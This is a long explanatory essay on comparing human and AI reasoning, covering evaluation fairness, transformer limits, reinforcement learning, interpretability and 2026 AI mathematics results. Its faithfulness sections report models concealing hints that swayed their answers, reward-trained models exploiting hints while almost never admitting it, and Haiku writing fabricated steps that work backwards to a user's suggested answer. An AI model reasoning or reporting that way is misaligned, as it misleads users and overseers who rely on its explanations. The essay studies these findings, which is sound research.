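Most of Firestone's machine examples are image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a program will label it a dog. The program receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look at a screen with imperfect eyes. That difference in input could explain the result, though some took it as evidence that machines and people process images in completely different ways. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the program and searched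 for alterations that still fooled it. The alterations they found also made the cat look doglike to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly called it a dog.

Researchers can also impose a machine's limits on people. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it seems because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than they would have by chance.

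A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and machines on different materials. Ullman and colleagues reported that people suddenly stop recognising an object once a cropped picture of it gets too small, whereas programs get worse gradually. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Christina Funke's group chose the crops by testing the programs instead, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

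It is risky to infer a limit on a whole type of network from the failure of a few. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. The failure seemed to survive fair testing, and Firestone took it to be a deep difference between people and machines. Kim and colleagues blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards, without feedback. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning.

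### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, to avoid implying that a model has knowledge in the human sense. They think researchers explain away a model's successes more readily than its failures. They suspect this is an overreaction to anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to machines without enough evidence.

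One form of this bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model must lack an ability because it failed a test of it, when something incidental, such as the wording of the question, caused the failure. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar by asking which was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better when tested by probability. Judging a sentence on request is an extra skill, which a model can lack even if it is sensitive to grammar.

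A model may also get too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that repeats an internal step before it answers, as many times as its users allow. In one question, someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. A network that has learnt a general method can also keep giving wrong answers because memorised examples interfere with it. Nanda and colleagues found this in networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2.

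It isn't always clear what counts as incidental. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places). Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which those models did badly without a tool. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

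A defence like this could excuse almost any failure, so it needs to be tested. If counting is the only obstacle, a model with a counting tool should solve the scrambled puzzles.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from the human one. On this view, competence depends on how general the method is, not on how closely it resembles human thinking. A network that learns a method of adding that works for any two numbers can add, even if no school teaches that method, whereas a network that looks up its answers in a huge stored table can't, because it fails on any sum missing from the table.

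### Lampinen's re-test

Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences like the one about the key. People were better at making a verb agree with a subject separated from it by several embedded clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation.

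Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to stand in for the preparation the people had received. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

This result removes the evidence that people were better at the task. It is weaker evidence that models are better, because the people never tried the deepest sentences. The examples may have taught the models an ability instead of revealing one, but the same is true of the training that people received, so the comparison is still fair in this respect if both sides get similar help.

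### Inflated ideas about people

A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means defining an ability in human terms while exaggerating how well humans perform. In some animal research, experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with a stranger on the other side of Plexiglas. Buckner thinks researchers overlooked these differences because they assumed human ability couldn't depend on such support.

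Buckner applies the idea to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. He counts a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than the usual one, because human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays its memories during sleep. This count is generous, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical, and it doesn't close every gap between people and machines. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life, so he would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head to match that.

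Buckner also distrusts the words "real" and "genuine". A critic who denies that machines do "real" learning can tighten the definition whenever a machine meets it. Some critics have said that real learners must be able to demonstrate what they have learnt from formal definitions, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk.

### High scores without the ability

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) think the best-known psychological tests, such as those of false belief, are probably contaminated, but they did not measure how much contamination raises scores.

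One way to check a test result is to write a new version of the test, as Recht and colleagues did for two popular image collections. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' ranking held up, but their accuracy differed a lot between the old and new versions. So a model that leads people by a few points on one version may lose that lead on another. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove contamination, though, because the new questions may be harder.

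Private questions prevent contamination, but they don't stop developers from building in a solution to a whole type of problem. This is one reason Chollet distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence. He notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers have done this with human intelligence tests, as Evans did in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY.

Models can also learn shortcuts, which are features that lead to right answers without the intended reasoning. Many image recognition programs rely on texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, the networks used shape instead. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text, even though how common the answer is has nothing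 to do with how hard the reasoning is.

Fluent text adds to the confusion. If a person writes like a competent lawyer, we can reasonably expect them to check whether the cases they cite exist, but a model can write in that style without checking. Sühr and colleagues think that publicity about models' bar exam results encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The example illustrates the danger, but it doesn't show that exam results influenced those lawyers.

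### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but if it displayed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate a test for a particular population. They write questions, try them on a sample of people and keep the ones whose answers vary together as their theory predicts. Measurement invariance means that the test works in the same way for another group. A simple model of one question is:

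Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

- Xᵢ is the score on question i.
- ξ is the underlying trait, such as reasoning ability.
- αᵢ is the score to expect when the trait is zero.
- λᵢ is the loading, which is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit.
- εᵢ is noise.

Full measurement invariance requires that people and models with the same level of the latent trait ξ have the same distribution of scores. A weaker version requires only that the loadings, which measure how much each score changes with ξ, are the same for people and models.

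Many intelligence tests ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards. People who can do this with longer lists tend to do better at other mental tasks, so the task's loading on general ability is positive. A language model has the whole list in its input, so its success may reveal little about its other abilities, and the loading for models could be close to zero.

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. These often pair an item with its reverse, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. The correlation between ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models, as if the models tended to agree or disagree with everything. This response bias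 explained 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% for people.

The scores also predict models' behaviour poorly and vary with the language of the test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The results did not match the models' behaviour on practical tasks, and in some cases ran in the opposite direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues found scores shifted by 5% to 20% when they translated the same item into another language.

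These results don't carry over directly to reasoning tests, because reasoning tests have right answers. Whether a comparison needs measurement invariance also depends on the claim. An IQ is informative mainly through its links to the other things a person can do, so "This model has an IQ of 130" needs measurement invariance, while "This model solved 80 of these 100 problems" doesn't. Researchers who compare cultures disagree about how strict to be, and *GYROval* points out that human surveys often fail the strict version between groups of people.

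### Which people, and how hard they tried

"Human level" can refer to a typical adult, an expert, the best individual or a team. Sometimes it refers to no measured group, because the benchmark has an answer key but no human scores. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people recruited online to judge questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average they agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. If a model matched the key on 95% of such questions, that would show only that it agreed with whoever wrote the key more often than these people did, even though its score would look superhuman.

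Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which is about accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making the same mistakes as people and being unsure about the same things. A machine can reason better than people at mathematics without being human-like.

Even experts can be a weak reference group. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study by Ayers and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT 195 questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The study compares ChatGPT fairly with forum posts, but it is a poor guide to how ChatGPT compares with what a doctor would say to a patient in a clinic.

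Group size matters most for claims about "the best human". If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A machine can therefore beat the best human in a small study and still lose to many people outside it. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score, partly because the uncertainty of a top score is hard to estimate.

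In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out that an algorithm, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without getting tired. They also note that some studies don't report how many people they tested or how expert those people were. Motivation is harder to equalise. Someone paid a flat fee for a short online session has little reason to spend an hour on one puzzle, so a low human score may reflect lack of effort.

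A machine's score depends on tools and time too. In a test, the software around a model, called a harness, manages its memory, tools and number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A person's score can also change a lot with a notebook, a search engine or another hour.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm tests people and a model on 100 scheduling problems. A typical adult costs $10 per problem, a specialist $40 per problem, and the model $0.50 per attempt.

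| Who, and under what rules | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult, one attempt | 45 | $1,000 |
| Average specialist, one attempt | 70 | $4,000 |
| Average specialist, with a second attempt at the 30 missed problems | 82 | $5,200 |
| Best of 50 specialists, one attempt | 88 | $4,000 |
| Model, one attempt | 60 | $50 |
| Model, ten attempts, any correct answer counts | 80 | $500 |
| Model, ten attempts, only its most frequent answer counts | 66 | $500 |

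With one attempt each, the model beats the typical adult but loses to the average specialist. With ten attempts, the model scores 80, ahead of the average specialist's 70 with one attempt, but the specialist scores 82 with two. The best specialist beats the model under all of these rules.

The model scores 80 only if something can pick out the right answer from ten. A computer can check a schedule against a list of requirements with very little computation, but nobody has such a checker for legal advice. There the firm might have to rely on the most frequent answer, and with these numbers the model would score 66, below the average specialist's 70.

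Cost changes the result again. For $500, a specialist could attempt 12 problems and would solve eight or nine, while the model would solve 80. But if a specialist had to check all 1,000 of the model's answers at $5 each, the bill would rise to $5,500, and paying the specialist to solve the problems would be cheaper.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison is good evidence about who reasons better at a task if it meets the following conditions:

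- The result could have gone against the claim. Sühr and colleagues give a counterexample from personality tests, where human averages are close to the middle of the scale. A model that always ticks the same box can land there too, because reversed items cancel out.
- The questions are new to both sides and come in several formats, so that neither memory nor a quirk of one format decides the outcome.
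- Both sides get equivalent instructions, examples, practice, time, attempts and tools. Where identical conditions would handicap one side, the researchers adapt the task and test whether the adaptation matters.
- The people match the claim. "Better than doctors" requires doctors who are working under normal conditions and have a reason to try.
- The report describes those people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for their number, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and any important differences between their test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why.
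- Both scores come with a margin of error. The same model can get very different results when it repeats a task, as Burnell and colleagues warn, so one run is not enough.
- The costs are public, including the cost of checking the answers.

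## How do current systems reason?

Current systems do much of their reasoning outside the neural network, in text that the model writes and programs that it runs, so extra attempts, tools and time can raise their scores. The network itself only predicts the next piece of a text.

### One token at a time

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and other layers process the information at each token. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, developers show the network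 real text and adjust its weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

The network applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the text ends with "2 + 2 =" or with a page-long problem. A longer text gives it more to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. This limits it when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the network must work out where it ends up after a list of a thousand swaps. The obvious method is to update the ball's position after each swap. Combining the swaps in pairs is quicker, but even that takes more layers as the list gets longer.

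A chain of thought avoids the problem. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new position depends only on the last one and the next swap. The text serves as memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each extra token.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Their results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

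| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only a small class of problems (TC⁰), which probably excludes the general shell game |
| About log n (ten for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best; probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the shell game |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through the one-way streets |
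| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The "probably" is there because the result depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that a polynomial number of steps can be far too many to run in practice. Li and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), similarly found that when networks store numbers with limited precision, writing out steps lets a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many.

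### Training on answers that a program can check

A model that has only learnt to predict text can already write out reasoning steps, because people do so in textbooks and forums. Developers make it much better at this with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They give the model a problem with a known answer, let it write several attempts, and have a program check each one. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

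One popular method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that attempt. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds by itself.

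### Does this training create new ability?

That limitation is the source of a dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce before this training.

Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate:

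pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains only wrong ones. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k = 5, there are C(8, 5) = 56 ways to choose five wrong attempts and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose any five. Pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, while pass@1 is 0.20.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. These are its scores, in percent, on two sets of mathematics problems that it did not train on:

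| Problem set | Measure | Base model | After 150 training steps | After 450 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | pass@1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| Omni-MATH | pass@256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | pass@1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500 | pass@256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

Training made the model far better at solving a problem on the first attempt. But when both models had 256 attempts, the base model did about as well as the trained one, and by the end of training the base model was slightly ahead. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

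The base model might have reached some correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, and the results there followed the same pattern, though in one list of problems the trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

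By contrast, a distilled model, which is a small model trained on chains of thought from a stronger one, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning, but that current reinforcement learning does not.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim. A curriculum is a sequence of training problems chosen to suit what the model can already do. It might help because, under the GRPO formula, a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail, but it may learn from that problem later, once training on easier ones has raised its chance of success. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more training would overtake the base model. Their models were small, with at most 32 billion weights, and they suggest that models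 which interact with an environment over many turns might learn more.

The dispute also depends on what "already could" means. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would find the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never would. If training raises the figure to 80% per step, the model succeeds about once in 87 attempts. It can then produce a new proof, even though training only made existing steps more likely. Yue and colleagues have good evidence that training adds no new ability on problems a base model can solve in a few hundred attempts. Their conclusion should not be extended to long research proofs, because no one could run enough attempts to find out what the base model could do.

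### Parallel attempts, tools and groups of agents

A high pass@256 is useful only if developers can pick out the right answer. They can use unit tests for code, for example, or Lean for formal mathematics, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Choosing the most common answer works well if the model's errors are scattered, but not if the model keeps making the same error. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

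*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. The harness is software that runs a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, with no person directing each round. In the shell game, the model could write a ten-line program to track the ball. The harness would run the program and add its output to the text, and the model would then only have to copy one number. Tools can therefore make up for many of the network's limits, provided the model identifies when it needs one.

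Developers can also divide a task between several agents, for example by having one propose a solution while another looks for mistakes. OpenAI divided its work on the Navier–Stokes problem between two models in much this way. A second agent helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, because copies of one model may all miss the same error.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

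Training that rewards only the final answer does not reward the model for accurately describing how it got there. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer. A common test is to plant a hint and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question normally, then again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. The six kinds of hint included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, and an answer key from an unauthorised source. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the question.

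The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, hints from a professor 53.9%, and hints from their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Young extended a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two models with the same six kinds of hint. Young reports that Chen's team found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. He suggests the figures differ because his hints were more explicit and his criterion was broader, and that the model may also have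 changed.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the scoring method. For his main figures, Young had another language model judge whether the chain of thought depended on the hint, which put acknowledgement of the professor at 53.9%. His second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", put it at 97.3%. Presumably many chains mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so chance may also explain some of the switches to the suggested option, and in those cases there was no influence to acknowledge.

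*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is flawed because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint such as a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for evidence on one side. The steps it then writes could still be the ones that produce the answer, even though they don't mention the opinion. To investigate this, *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes cutting the chain at a chosen sentence, having the model continue from there many times, and measuring how the distribution of final answers changes. This can distinguish a hint that causes one glaring error from one that slightly biases the whole chain.

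In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on an answer by measuring the probability of each possible answer after every written step. The model typically went through several temporary guesses, then shifted sharply, often in one step, to an answer that no longer changed. It kept writing well beyond that point, and stopping it there shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern and connects it to training, which rewards the outcome and gives the model no incentive to reveal that it has already settled on an answer.

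These methods can mislead too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case in which a model's internal signals favoured one answer while its written derivation arrived at another. But in another case, the signal appeared only when the model wrote "the minimum value is 16", not during the step that contained the inference, so the measurement may sometimes detect that the model is about to write an answer rather than that it has worked one out.

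Whether the written steps matter probably depends on the problem. If a question is easy enough for a single pass through the network, the model can reach an answer early, and the text can have little effect on it. For a long shell game, Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a single pass isn't enough, so without a tool the model has to use the text. When Lanham and colleagues, whom Young cites, cut short Claude models' chains of reasoning or inserted mistakes in them, the effect on the answer differed greatly between tasks. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for planting hints, but many may need little written reasoning.

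### Tracing the steps inside the network

Some reasoning takes place within a single pass and leaves no text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a concept such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they checked the map by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

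Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the middle step did affect the answer. The map also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut was operating alongside the two-step route.

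To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other looked up the last digit in a stored table, where 6 and 9 give 5. Together they gave 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learnt to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to do it.

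In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. The two results don't establish how every model adds, but they make it unwise to infer a model's method from its explanation.

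Haiku's chains of thought could mislead in a more worrying way. In one experiment, when a user suggested an answer to a calculation the model could not do, it worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that led to it. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match. On a calculation the model could do, the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

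Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Haiku is also much older and weaker than Astra. The examples show that these mechanisms can exist in a language model, but not how common they are in the systems that now do research mathematics.

### Reasoning or retrieval?

Reasoning, in a sense that could apply to both people and machines, means working out an answer from intermediate results rather than retrieving a stored one, by a method that also works for combinations nobody has stored. This definition leaves open whether the machine understands what it is doing. The philosopher John Searle denied that any computer program does.

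The best argument that models retrieve rather than reason is that every traced step looks like a lookup. "Dallas is in Texas", "the capital of Texas is Austin" and "6 + 9 = 15" all appear many times in the training data. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly selects among solutions the base model had already learnt from human writing. Some of the visible "reasoning" comes after the answer is settled, or works backwards from an answer that someone else supplied. A sceptic can conclude that the model retrieves fragments of human reasoning and joins them plausibly.

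The best case for reasoning starts from the same evidence. People also memorise state capitals and the addition table, and they reason by combining those facts. Haiku's answer changed to Sacramento when researchers changed the intermediate state, which would not happen if the model had only looked up the whole sentence. Its feature for adding 6 and 9 also worked in text that didn't look like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

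Haiku can also plan. Before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

The case for reasoning is stronger in these short examples, because storing facts separately and combining them is what distinguishes a general method from a huge table of answers. But a two-step recall takes little reasoning, and a model that reliably combines two facts could still go wrong after two hundred steps. Testing this requires long problems, including larger versions of familiar puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data.

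## Have AI systems out-reasoned the best mathematicians?

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of reasoning because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. Until 2026, however, most evidence about machine reasoning came from problems people had already solved.

### Olympiads and FrontierMath

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a result reported in *Nature*. The conditions were unequal, because people translated the problems into the formal language Lean for the systems, which took up to three days to solve some of them.

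A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that their language models had scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold, while reading the problems in English and keeping to the students' time limit. The IMO's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI's result was unofficial because the company had asked three former medallists to mark the answers. Neither model solved the sixth problem, and five students got full marks, so the best students were still ahead.

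FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, each with a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the problems were now too easy for scores to separate the top models.

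These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. But the errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the remaining problems.

Someone already knew the answers to all these problems, so even a perfect score could not show that Astra had gone beyond what mathematicians can do. The score is better evidence of breadth, because the problems come from many fields and most mathematicians specialise in one or two. The grading program checks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit even if its argument has a gap.

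### Open problems in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Nobody knew how fast the maximum grows for large n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's conjecture about this growth. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

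OpenAI's September result was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

- u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid.
- p is the pressure, which pushes fluid from places where it is high to places where it is low.
- ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths out differences in speed.
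- f is any outside force, such as stirring.
- The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Its official statement allows a claimed breakdown to involve a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's agents claimed one of this kind. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on forced breakdown in certain fluid equations the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, so OpenAI was not far ahead of its rivals.

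In November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, in which a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed with no outside force. This is stronger because zero force also counts as a smooth force. Their paper depends on a numerical certificate that its online repository listed as not yet released, according to the Hindustan Times. People have also not verified OpenAI's proof as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report.

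In October OpenAI released hundreds of other results at once, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop". The release consisted of 722 manuscripts. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of them and warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. This count needn't match the number of manuscripts, because one result can take up two manuscripts and a manuscript may contain nothing significant. Either number is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

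### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this doubt about selection, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that one could reasonably ask of the earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

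The hypothesis is about how primes thin out. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Bernhard Riemann connected this in 1859 to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. ζ(s) is connected to the primes because it also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p.

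The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It has infinitely many other zeros, all with a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception, but checking zeros individually could not rule one out.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, which is 130 more than the actual 78,498. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference for all but small x is less than √x × ln x / (8π), which is about 550 when x is a million. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would let the difference grow roughly like x^0.8 instead of x^0.5, so the error for primes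 up to 10²⁰ could be around 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁰.

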